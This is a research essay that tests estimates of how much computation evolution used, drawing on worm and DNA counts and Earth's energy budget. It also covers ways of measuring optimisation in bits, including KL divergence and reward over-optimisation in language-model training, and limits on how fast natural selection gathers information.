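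Assuming one operation per atom per second, however, makes the total too low, and this error is much larger. Atoms affect one another, so the computation needed to simulate them rises faster than their number. Programs that track individual atoms also advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. Even one operation per atom per step would raise the total to 10^75 FLOP.

If only an animal's number of offspring matters, a re-run of evolution can leave out anything that doesn't affect that number and summarise much of the rest, so the argument about DNA doesn't lead to a simulation of atoms either. For example, a simulated heart could be a single number for how quickly the animal tires. Meandering Moose is right that neurons have no special place in natural selection, but this is as much a reason to simplify the neurons as to add the atoms.

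Landenmark and her co-authors counted gene transcription, a process at a scale between neurons and atoms. When a cell uses a gene, an enzyme moves along the DNA and copies it into RNA. They counted the transcription of each base, a single letter of DNA, as one operation. They estimated that all living things contain 5.3 × 10^37 bases and multiplied this by a transcription speed of 30 bases per second, which gives about 10^39 operations per second. Plants and bacteria hold almost all of the DNA. Animals have less than 1% of it, but by the same method they would still perform about 10^37 operations per second, a trillion times Cotra's figure for their nervous systems.

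Landenmark and colleagues present this as the biosphere's potential power, and acknowledge that nobody knows how much DNA is being transcribed at any moment. Actively growing *E. coli* bacteria transcribe about a quarter of their genes, and the share in nature is probably much lower. A bigger problem is that their method multiplies the speed of one enzyme, thirty bases per second, by the number of bases, which assumes that an enzyme is working on every base. That many enzymes could not fit, because each one covers several dozen bases.

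Counting enzymes gives a more realistic figure. *C. elegans* has about 1,000 cells. If each contains 1,000 working enzymes, and each enzyme transcribes 30 bases per second, the worm transcribes 1,000 × 1,000 × 30 = 3 × 10^7 bases per second. The published method, applied to the same worm's DNA, would give about 6 × 10^12. If transcribing a base counts as one FLOP, using 3 × 10^7 as e in the formula gives a total of 3 × 10^44 FLOP. This supports Cotra's suspicion that DNA could account for more computation than neurons in the simplest animals.

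That last condition is doubtful. Copying a letter is not an arithmetic operation, and much transcription only replaces worn-out parts of the cell, which a re-run would not need to repeat. But cells also do things that are more like computation, such as recognising infections or adjusting growth to the food supply, and a count of neurons leaves those out too. No unit so far covers this activity without also including much routine chemistry.

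### What a re-run could leave out

Cotra considered how much computation environments would take, but added no term for it to her calculations. For an AI trained on text, images or video, supplying the data takes almost no computation compared with running the model. She was less sure about an AI that has to learn by acting in a rich simulated world, but still thought the model would probably take most of the computation. At the time, programs that played video games used roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and she expected larger models to play the same games better. If a world needed several intelligent agents, they could be copies of one model.

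This is a good argument when the model is large. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain-sized model performs 2,000 times as much computation as a computer running Minecraft. But that computer performs 50 million times as much computation as the nervous system of a nematode, Cotra's average ancestor. Her expectation about environments may well be right for the other anchors but wrong for the evolution anchor, because most of the animals it counts are worms.

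A re-run of evolution would need far less computation if it left out the worms. Giving a Minecraft computer to each of the 10^10 animals assumed earlier for the human line would take about 10^38 FLOP over 600 million years, a thousandth of Cotra's figure. The remaining computation could be used to simulate a thousand times as many animals or add a thousand times as much detail. But leaving out the worms assumes that soil, food and parasites can be simple background processes, and that nothing important depended on worms and other small creatures evolving too.

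Better simulation methods would also help. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers simulate a worm's internal muscle sensation*, an early OpenWorm prototype took 72 hours to compute a third of a second of swimming. The new version takes 135 seconds per simulated second, which makes it almost 6,000 times faster. Some of that gain probably comes from faster chips, which save time but don't reduce the number of operations. The simplifications in BAAIWorm cut the number of operations by a factor of at least 500, on the estimates above. But Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress comes from machine learning, and simulations of bodies and soil may improve more slowly.

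Ahuja and Schmidt first tried to answer Sempere's two questions but gave up. They spent about five hours on how much computation it would take to simulate Earth's history, and could not tell how this would grow with the number of interactions, which would be far larger than in any existing simulation. The environment also did not arise from operations that anyone could count. They then spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that would be sufficient. They considered including only the detail that human senses can detect, but that would leave out microorganisms, which have greatly influenced evolution.

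They stopped mainly because the search defeated the purpose of the anchor. The evolution anchor is appealing because it starts from what did produce intelligence, whereas a smaller world with fewer animals would give an estimate of what might have been enough. The 10^38 FLOP estimate for a re-run without worms has this weakness. It is a thousand times lower than Cotra's figure, but nobody has seen intelligence evolve in a world without worms.

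## Checking the total against Earth's energy supply

The estimates so far all depend on guesses about very small animals. We can check them separately using energy, because computation takes energy and nearly all the energy that life uses comes from the Sun. If the estimated number of operations would have taken more energy than life had, the estimate is too high.

### The least energy a computation can take

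Landauer's limit is the least energy it takes to erase one bit of information. A bit of memory has two possible states, and erasing it sets it to zero whichever state it was in, so two different pasts lead to the same present. Physics does not allow the difference between them to vanish. It passes into the surroundings as heat, and the minimum amount is:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm day, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erasure, so one joule can power at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

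The limit applies to erasing data, not to arithmetic itself, so a machine that never erased anything could in principle avoid it. The details also depend on what the machine erases. In *The Landauer Limit and Thermodynamics of Biological Systems*, Wolpert and Grochow quote the physicist Charles Bennett's point that erasing random data can be thermodynamically reversible, while erasing data whose value is already known is not. Deriving a limit on FLOP from a limit on erasures therefore requires assuming that each FLOP erases some minimum number of bits.

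Carlsmith's study for Coefficient Giving applied the same reasoning to a single brain. A brain running on 20 watts at body temperature could erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s, a figure seven million times lower, was more likely than not enough to match a brain's abilities. The physical limit is therefore a very loose bound for brains, and a useful estimate for a planet has to be far below the planet's limit.

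### Erdil's 10^45

Ege Erdil, a researcher who has worked at Epoch AI, applied the limit to the whole Earth in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year and radiates about the same amount back into space. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of deep space, that would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. As Ahuja and Schmidt set out his steps, he then made four reductions:

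| Reason for the reduction | Orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- |
| Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K | 2 |
| Each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real systems use far more energy than the limit | 4 to 5 |
| Evolution did not use most of the energy | 2 to 3 |

Together these come to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude by Erdil's estimate. He used 11, which leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. A figure near the low end of his range is appropriate for an upper limit, because a smaller reduction leaves a higher total.

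A comparison with the brain supports the reductions for erasures per FLOP and for inefficiency, which look like guesses. Together they come to between six and eight orders of magnitude, and Carlsmith's estimate for the brain is just under seven orders of magnitude below its physical limit. Erdil's figure therefore in effect assumes that all life computes about as efficiently as a human brain. Trees and bacteria presumably do not, so 10^45 is a loose upper bound for nervous systems. It is consistent with Cotra's 10^41, but too far above it to be much of a check on her count.

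### Ahuja and Schmidt's lower limits

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the limit by using human energy efficiency. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, a brain performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts, so counting the whole body's energy use lowers the rate to about 10^13 FLOP per joule. They reasoned that the average joule of sunlight supports less computation than a joule used by a human, because most sunlight powers no information processing. Applying the human rate to all sunlight should therefore give an upper limit.

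That is how they reached 6 × 10^40 FLOP for the brain and 2 × 10^40 for the body, but redoing the sum for the brain gives a very different answer:

4 × 10^24 joules a year × 10^9 years × 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule = 2 × 10^47 FLOP

This is about three million times their figure, and the gap for the body is similar. The reductions they discuss leave a factor of more than 1,000 unexplained. They note that clouds, air and the ground reflect 23% of sunlight and that the atmosphere absorbs another 29%, which accounts for a factor of two. Erdil's allowance for energy that evolution did not use accounts for at most another factor of 1,000.

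Ahuja and Schmidt most likely left out the factor of a billion years. Alongside the upper limits, they give best guesses of 8.67 × 10^37 FLOP for the brain method and 1.79 × 10^37 for the body method. Dividing each by its own FLOP per joule gives the same energy, 1.7 × 10^24 joules, a little under half of what Earth absorbs in a single year. Their version of Erdil's method also fits this explanation, since at 3 K that much energy is enough for 6 × 10^46 erasures, close to their reported upper limit of 6.19 × 10^46.

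The upper limit for the brain method is exactly 700 times the best guess, as it would be if they had allowed for a brain that performs 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s. With that assumption, the whole gap closes:

2 × 10^47 ÷ 10^9 × 0.43 × 700 = 6 × 10^40

The reconstruction also reproduces the published upper limit for the body method if the person eats only 1,500 kilocalories a day. Other inputs could produce the same totals, so this does not confirm an error. Ahuja and Schmidt published their work as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked. If the reconstruction is right, restoring the billion years raises their best guess for the brain method to about 9 × 10^46 and the upper limit to 6 × 10^49. Either way, their published limits are not good evidence that Cotra's total is too high.

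### From sunlight to nervous tissue

Calculating a tighter limit requires estimating how much of the energy in sunlight reaches neurons. The sources below provide the inputs but not the calculation itself, and some of its steps are guesses.

*The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components* (Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues, 2023) estimates that photosynthesis captures about 2,800 terawatts of light (a terawatt, TW, is 10^12 watts). About a tenth of this, 280 TW, becomes chemical energy that living things can use. That is one part in 450 of the sunlight Earth absorbs, which is within Erdil's allowance of one part in 100 to 1,000. Plants, algae and photosynthetic bacteria use 170 TW of the chemical energy themselves, leaving 110 TW for everything else.

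Microbes use most of that remainder. The best figures for the animals' share come from the open ocean. Steinberg and Landry (2017), in *Zooplankton and the Ocean Carbon Cycle*, report that drifting animals between 0.2 and 20 millimetres long, most of them small crustaceans called copepods, breathe out 13 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Hoehler et al.'s rule of thumb is that respiring one kilogram of carbon a year yields about one watt, so these animals use about 13 TW. The true figure could be quite different, because estimates of the animals' share of ocean respiration range from under 1% to over 50%, depending on region, depth and method (BioNumbers, *Contribution of metazooplankton to respiration in the ocean*).

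On land, soil life uses about 50 TW, again mostly in microbes. Livestock use 3.9 TW and people 1.1 TW. Allowing 7 TW for all animals on land and on the seabed brings the total for animals to 20 TW. A range of 2 to 50 TW seems fair.

Only part of that goes to nervous tissue. Mink, Blumenschine and Adams (1981) examined 42 species in *Ratio of central nervous system to body metabolism in vertebrates* and concluded that most vertebrates use between 2% and 8% of their resting energy on the brain and spinal cord. Humans use about 20%. A reasonable middle value is 5%, although worms and copepods may not follow the vertebrate pattern, and active animals use more energy on muscle than resting ones do. At 5%, all the nervous systems on Earth would together use 1 TW.

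The table multiplies each amount of power by 600 million years (1.9 × 10^16 seconds) and by the brain's 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule.

| Energy counted | Power (TW) | Total FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 130,000 | 10^47 |
| Light captured by photosynthesis | 2,800 | 3 × 10^45 |
| Chemical energy from photosynthesis | 280 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Energy left for other life | 110 | 10^44 |
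| Energy used by animals | 20 | 2 × 10^43 |
| Energy used by nervous tissue | 1 | 10^42 |

The final total is ten times Cotra's and less than twice the estimate of 6 × 10^41 from counting worms and arthropods. If animals use 2 to 50 TW and nervous tissue uses 2% to 10% of that, the total is between 4 × 10^40 and 5 × 10^42.

Today's rate of photosynthesis is a reasonable rough estimate of the average over the 600 million years since the first animals. *The geologic history of primary productivity* (2023) estimates that photosynthesis now fixes about 250 billion tonnes of carbon a year and has fixed 10^11 to 10^12 billion tonnes since life began. At today's rate, 600 million years of photosynthesis would fix 1.5 × 10^11 billion tonnes. Even if all photosynthesis in Earth's history had happened since the first animals, the average rate would have been at most about seven times today's. It was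 probably lower than today's, because land plants now do about half of all photosynthesis and were absent early in the period.

### What the agreement is worth

The energy total and Cotra's count are not fully independent, because both count one operation each time a synapse fires. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, both would rise a hundredfold. The comparison suggests that Cotra assumed a plausible amount of nervous tissue, but it provides little evidence about how much computation that tissue performs.

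A similar check works for a single worm. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues estimate in *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* that the world's soils contain 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes weighing about 0.3 billion tonnes in total, or 0.7 micrograms each. If a tenth of this is carbon, and a worm uses energy at the average resting rate that Hoehler and colleagues found across species (0.012 watts per gram of carbon), it runs on about 8 × 10^-10 watts. At 10^4 FLOP/s, it performs about 10^13 FLOP per joule, the same as a human body. The inputs are too rough to support such a close match, but the check shows that Cotra's estimate doesn't require the worm to be unusually efficient.

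The energy supply is more informative about the extreme totals. The high total in the earlier sensitivity table was 3 × 10^45 FLOP. To reach it on 1 TW, nervous systems would have had to perform 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP per joule. At Landauer's limit, that leaves enough energy for about 2,200 erasures per FLOP. Erdil assumes that a FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, so neurons would have to operate within a factor of about 2 to 20 of the physical minimum. He puts real systems four or five orders of magnitude above that minimum, so the high total can be set aside. This argument doesn't depend on the synapse convention, but it does depend on Erdil's guess about erasures.

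Energy also rules out the published figure of 10^39 DNA letters transcribed per second across the biosphere. Adding one letter to a strand of RNA uses roughly 10^-19 joules, so that rate would take 10^20 watts, several hundred times all the sunlight Earth absorbs. The alternative estimate, based on counting the working enzymes in a worm, is 3 × 10^7 letters per second, which would take less than 1% of the worm's energy.

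### Why energy does not limit a re-run

All these limits apply to the computation that organisms performed. As Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself, so a planet's energy supply may not be enough to simulate what happened on it.

Simulating one second of the OpenWorm worm's body takes at least about 5 × 10^11 FLOP. Even a computer as efficient as a human brain would need 0.01 joules for that, more than ten million times what the living worm uses in a second. The simulation has to calculate how fluid moves through the body, whereas in a living worm the fluid moves without any calculation.

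Giving every animal in Cotra's count such a body would take at least 5 × 10^48 FLOP. At the brain's energy efficiency, all the sunlight Earth absorbs in a billion years would power only 4% of that computation. With the simpler BAAIWorm body, the total is 10^45 to 10^46 FLOP, and the same sunlight could power at least 20 times the computation needed. Comparing the total with Earth's energy supply therefore doesn't settle whether a re-run is possible.

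## Measuring optimisation in bits

The totals so far, in operations and joules, measure the resources evolution used, not how much selection it achieved. An example with coins shows the difference.

Suppose the aim is to get as many heads as possible from 100 simulated coins. Two programs each have 1,000 tries. In each try, a program changes the coins and counts the heads, so both perform roughly the same number of operations. The first program tosses all the coins afresh each time and keeps its best result, which is typically about 66 heads. The second turns over one randomly chosen coin at a time, and turns it back if the number of heads has fallen. It reaches 100 heads after about 450 tries on average, and only about one run in 500 fails to get there within 1,000 tries.

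### Yudkowsky's measure

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring a search by how small a target it hits. One ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best, finds the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and converts that share into bits:

bits = −log2(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good. In the coin example, a random toss gives 66 or more heads about nine times in 10,000, so the first program scores about 10 bits, like the breeder who picked the tallest of 1,000 plants. Only one of the 2^100 arrangements is all heads, so the second program scores 100 bits.

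With independent tries, each further bit takes twice as many tries, so reaching 100 heads by fresh tosses would take about 10^30. The second program avoids this doubling because a coin that already shows heads stays that way, so it never has to get every coin right in a single try. The last coin takes the longest, 100 tries on average, but turning it adds 6.7 bits. Gaining the same 6.7 bits with the first program would multiply the number of tries by about 100.

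Keeping gains helps only if the score shows partial progress. If the program could learn only whether all 100 coins were heads, turning them one at a time would be no better than guessing. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the measure misses this, because a program that can climb a single hill and one that can find the highest peak in a mountain range get the same number of bits if their targets are equally small. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, and that the shape of the landscape determines how much effort a given kind of search needs to hit it.

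### What the score depends on

The measure requires the actual outcome, an ordering of outcomes, and a baseline, which is the probability of each outcome if nothing had been optimising.

Someone has to fix the ordering without looking at the result. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, so it would score 30 bits if an observer decided afterwards that it had been the aim. To guard against this, Yudkowsky treats something as an optimiser only if describing its goal and power shortens the overall description of what happens. A random-looking sequence fails this test because describing the goal takes as many bits as writing out the sequence.

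The baseline can change the score just as much. If the coins are weighted to land heads 90% of the time, 100 heads scores only 15 bits. Outside games of chance, it is often unclear which baseline is right. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that working out the default probabilities is most of the problem. For a genome, the baseline could be random DNA or an ancestor's DNA, and the two would give very different results.

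The score also depends on how one describes the outcomes. Someone who lists only the number of heads, from 0 to 100, and treats all 101 numbers as equally likely will give 100 heads a score of 6.7 bits. Adding useless possibilities raises the score. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post considered the search for a program that compresses the human genome. Allowing programs of up to ten gigabytes instead of one probably makes the search no harder, but it adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same solution if every program counts equally.

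The score also leaves out the number of tries, the time taken and the computation performed. A commenter on the 2008 post compared two tasks that each involve writing ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, and producing either scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to write a string that would play as a pleasant song. Far more strings would do that, so the task scores fewer bits, although it is much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program for it. Someone who had to try random strings would find it harder than the song.

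A process can also use many resources and score few bits. An AI whose only goal is to stop one fair coin from landing heads can score at most one bit, however much energy and equipment it uses. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), one participant argued that the measure already accounts for resource use implicitly. It does so only if using resources lowers an outcome's rank in the ordering. If the ordering ranks animals by intelligence, the number of animals that died along the way doesn't affect the score.

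Scores for independent problems add up, which can also mislead. A machine that solves a puzzle with eight positions scores 3 bits, and if it solves the puzzle again the total is 6, although the machine has not improved. A total for evolution similarly depends on how many species and traits it includes.

Using what would have happened without the optimiser as the baseline can also mislead, because the outcome might have happened anyway. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well while, unknown to him, the champion Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so by this baseline his contribution is negative, even though he is choosing his moves in order to win.

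### Later proposals

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a much smaller target set, and still does so if something disturbs it on the way. This definition does not require asking what would have happened without the optimiser. One example of such a system is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer, whereas most other software would crash or give a wrong result.

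Filan thinks this definition handles his Go example, at least against a weaker opponent. It depends on whether the player steers the game towards a win from many different positions, regardless of the champion waiting behind him. The definition also works when the optimiser and the thing it optimises aren't separate, as in a growing tree. But robustness has many dimensions. A ball rolling into a valley will recover from a push but not from a wall across its path, while a robot could carry the ball over the wall. Flint suggests asking how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be, but he doesn't combine the answers into a single number.

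Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, keeps Yudkowsky's number but measures the change between two states:

relative optimisation = bits of the final state − bits of the starting state

This corrects for a head start. A breeder who begins with a plant in the top quarter (2 bits) and ends with a one-in-a-thousand plant (10 bits) gets credit for 8 bits. It also removes an oddity in the original measure, which gives an average state one bit although nothing has optimised it. Altair doesn't require the ordering to be anyone's preference, so the measure can apply to processes without a mind, including evolution. The choice of baseline remains open. For a rocket that brings samples home from another planet, one could assume that it could have ended up anywhere in the surrounding space, or only where its fuel could have taken it. The second assumption gives a lower score.

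A single result can be due to luck, so MacDermott scores an action by the average number of bits over all the outcomes it might have. He measures the bits against an explicit default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if one does nothing or takes some standard action. If eight outcomes are equally likely by default, an action that leads to the best of them half the time and to the worst otherwise scores 1.5 bits, even if it succeeds on the one occasion that someone observes.

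All these versions use only the order of the outcomes, ignoring how much better one is than another. *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees 3 scores 0.58 bits. A gamble with equal chances of 0 and 4 scores 0.79 bits, although its average value is 2.

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, had already proposed a measure that accounts for the size of an improvement. His code describes desirable states of the world in fewer bits than undesirable ones, so optimising the world means shortening its description in that code. For any way of assigning values to a finite set of outcomes, there is a code for which shortening the average description is equivalent to raising the average value.

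However, MacDermott points out that the number of bits then depends on the scale of the values. If the code suits a world with 4 heads to every tail, turning a coin from tails to heads shortens the description by 2 bits. With a code for a world with 16 heads to every tail, the same change shortens it by 4 bits. Both codes rank every arrangement of coins in the same order but give different numbers of bits, so we can use Wentworth's bits to tell which of two searches did more only if we measure both with the same code.

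MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure without such defects. They wanted the score to change smoothly, to stay the same if someone rescales or shifts the values, to be zero when the average value hasn't changed, and to rise whenever the average value rises. They also wanted the score of a random mixture of actions to be the average of the actions' separate scores. They proved that any measure with all these properties is the average value on a chosen scale, so it would add no information beyond the values themselves.

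Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that meets every requirement except the last. It scores an action by the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would have achieved an equally good average result, so an action gets no credit for wasted changes. It measures disturbance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. But Garrabrant applies KL divergence in a direction that gives an infinite score to any action certain to produce the best possible outcome. The second coin program would be nearly certain to do so after 1,000 tries, so this version is unsuitable for comparing searches that nearly always succeed.

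### Divergence from a starting model

Machine learning researchers use KL divergence to measure how far a training method has moved a language model from its starting point. They usually calculate it in the opposite direction from Garrabrant:

KL divergence = average of log(new probability ÷ starting probability), over the new model's outputs

Base-2 logarithms give the divergence in bits. Most papers use natural logarithms, which give it in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. If the new model produces only the best thousandth of the starting model's outputs, in the same proportions as before, each of those outputs becomes 1,000 times as likely. The divergence is then log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. This equals Yudkowsky's score, but the baseline is now clearly defined as the starting model.

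The simplest way to optimise a model's output is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the best. An answer that beats a share q of the starting model's answers becomes n × q^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used:

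KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Answers sampled (n) | log2 n (bits) | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 18.5 |

The divergence is slightly below log2 n because the winner isn't always in the top 1/n of the starting model's answers.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two possible answers and gives each half the time, drawing 1,000 samples and keeping the best nearly always yields the better answer. That makes the better answer about twice as likely, a divergence of about 1 bit, while the formula gives 8.5 bits.

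The direction of the comparison matters much more. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n nats for the reverse direction. For 1,000 samples, that is 992 nats, compared with 5.9 in the forward direction. The difference is so large because sampling makes poor answers almost impossible, and the reverse direction gives those answers enormous weight.

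### Why equal divergence does not mean equal gain

Training can change a model's behaviour a lot without improving it. Suppose a model used to open one answer in 1,000 with a certain phrase, and training makes it open every answer that way. If the phrase has no effect on quality, the model has diverged from its starting point by about 10 bits without getting any better.

Gao and colleagues found a large difference of this kind between two methods while studying over-optimisation, in which training against an imperfect score eventually makes the real results worse. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's preferences. They then optimised a language model against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

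One method was best-of-n sampling. The other was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to raise its score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed a different curve for each:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it on samples of up to 60,000.

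Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the previous step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of the changes to the model have nothing to do with the score, so Gao and colleagues advised against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, although it gave clean trends within each one. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, but reinforcement learning still eventually reached a higher gold score.

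The same kind of curve appears without a separate proxy model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4 judging its answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Later theory explains why best-of-n achieves such a high average score for its divergence. The highest average score possible at a given divergence comes from multiplying each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a variant that picks randomly among the n answers, favouring those with high scores. The divergence between the variant's output distribution and this ideal one shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

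Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain that holds for any method, assuming that the quality of the possible answers follows independent normal distributions:

average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true quality, K is the divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a question. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a K of 5.9, so the gain can't exceed 3.4σ. When the choice is based on true quality, the average gain is 3.2σ, close to the limit. A method whose 5.9 nats come entirely from irrelevant changes gains nothing and still satisfies the formula.

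The second term in the formula limits the gain, however large the divergence. With 1,000 comparisons, if one answer in 100 is relevant, the gain can't exceed 2.5σ, and any divergence beyond about 3 nats is wasted or harmful. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted relationship using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the model's outputs. Divergence therefore sets a ceiling on the gain, but the gain also depends on the method and on how much information the method has about quality.

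### A checklist for comparing two searches

A breeder who picks the tallest of a million plants achieves 20 bits of selection, while best-of-1,000 sampling moves a language model by at most 8.5 bits. These figures don't show that the breeder ran the stronger search, because plant height and the quality of text have different baselines and different targets. Anyone who wants to compare two searches in bits should check four things:

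1. Both scores use the same baseline. If the searches began from different points, subtract the bits that each starting point already had.
2. Both searches have the same target, fixed before anyone looks at the results, and the scores apply to the same stage. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) points out that the moment of scoring is a free choice, and a search that is ahead early on may be behind later.
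3. Both scores use the same description of the possible outcomes, at the same level of detail. If the measure is KL divergence, the direction and the units must match too.
4. Resources appear separately, as the number of tries and the computation performed. Dividing them by the bits gives a figure that changes with the size of the search. Independent sampling takes about 100 tries per bit when it picks the best of 1,000, but about 50,000 per bit when it picks the best of a million.

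## How many bits natural selection gathered

We measure evolution's optimisation in bits by comparing what selection produced with what would have happened if genetic variants had made no difference to reproductive success. Selection acts on any trait that affects reproduction, so the total covers teeth, livers and immune systems as well as brains. Geneticists have been estimating how fast selection can gather these bits since the 1950s, and their answers range from a fraction of a bit per generation to thousands.

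### The one-bit limit

Suppose half the offspring in each generation survive to breed. Even if every carrier of some variant survives, the variant's share of the population can at most double. A variant carried by one animal in 1,024 therefore needs at least ten generations to spread to all of them. Without selection, it would have had one chance in 1,024 of taking over, so its success scores 10 bits. Ten bits in ten generations is one bit per generation. In general:

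maximum bits per generation = log2(offspring born ÷ offspring that breed)

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, gives the example of parents who have 16 children, of whom two survive on average, which lets selection gather at most 3 bits. He took about 1 bit as typical for mammals, because selection does not remove exactly the least fit. The limit applies to a whole interbreeding population, not to each animal. A million deer that lose half their young each year gain at most one bit a year between them, and that bit is divided among all the traits under selection.

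The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had found a related limit in 1957 by counting deaths. Let p be the share of the population that carries a better variant, and let s be the extra fraction of non-carriers that die in each generation. Then:

deaths due to selection, per generation = s × (1 − p)

rise in p, per generation ≈ s × p × (1 − p)

Dividing the deaths in each generation by the rise in the variant's share, p, leaves 1/p, so the strength of selection cancels out. Weak selection kills fewer animals per generation but takes proportionally longer. As the variant spreads from a starting share p0 to every animal, the deaths add up to ln(1/p0) times the population, or 9.2 times the population if it starts in one animal in 10,000. Haldane estimated that in real species, where genes come in pairs, the deaths often total about 30 times the population. He suggested that replacing one variant with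 another takes about 300 generations on average, so selection kills about a tenth of the population in each.

Four years later Kimura, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, converted this cost into information. He defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability that something would arise by chance. For the variant above, that is log2(1/p0), which equals Haldane's simple cost divided by ln 2:

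bits per generation = cost per generation ÷ ln 2

Kimura used a cost of 0.199 per generation, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that the ancestors of higher animals had gathered about 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. At that rate, this would take about 3.5 × 10^8 generations, or one generation about every year and a half. Haldane's slower pace, with a cost of 0.1, gives at most 0.14 bits per generation.

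Kimura's bits measure how unlikely a variant was to spread, not how much information its spread left in the genome. A variant that spreads from one copy in 10,000 to every copy counts as 13 bits. But DNA has only four letters, so specifying the letter now at that position takes at most 2 bits. If every successful variant counted as 13 bits and changed one letter, Kimura's 10^8 bits would represent about 8 million changes, which would leave at most about 1.5 × 10^7 bits in the DNA.

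Haldane's calculation assumes hard selection, in which an animal's genes set its chance of survival regardless of its competitors. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane’s dilemma applies only to hard selection* argues that his limit on the pace of change holds only in that case. If 1,000 fish hatch in a pond with food for 100, then 900 will die whatever their genes, and selection affects only which ones. Selection can act through those deaths without adding to them, so improvements can spread faster than Haldane thought. Kimura and Crow, in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, also report Feller's argument that selection may require far fewer deaths than Haldane calculated, because he neglected the resulting change in the population. Survival still sets a limit under either objection. If one fish in ten breeds, a variant's share can rise at most tenfold per generation, which is 3.3 bits.

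### Worden's speed limit

Robert Worden published a more general version of the limit in 1995. According to his restatement in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022), a species whose pairs have N offspring on average can gain at most about log2(N/2) bits per generation over the long run, which is one bit with four offspring per pair. Worden spent most of the 1995 paper arguing that the same limit holds with sexual reproduction, finite populations and partly isolated groups.

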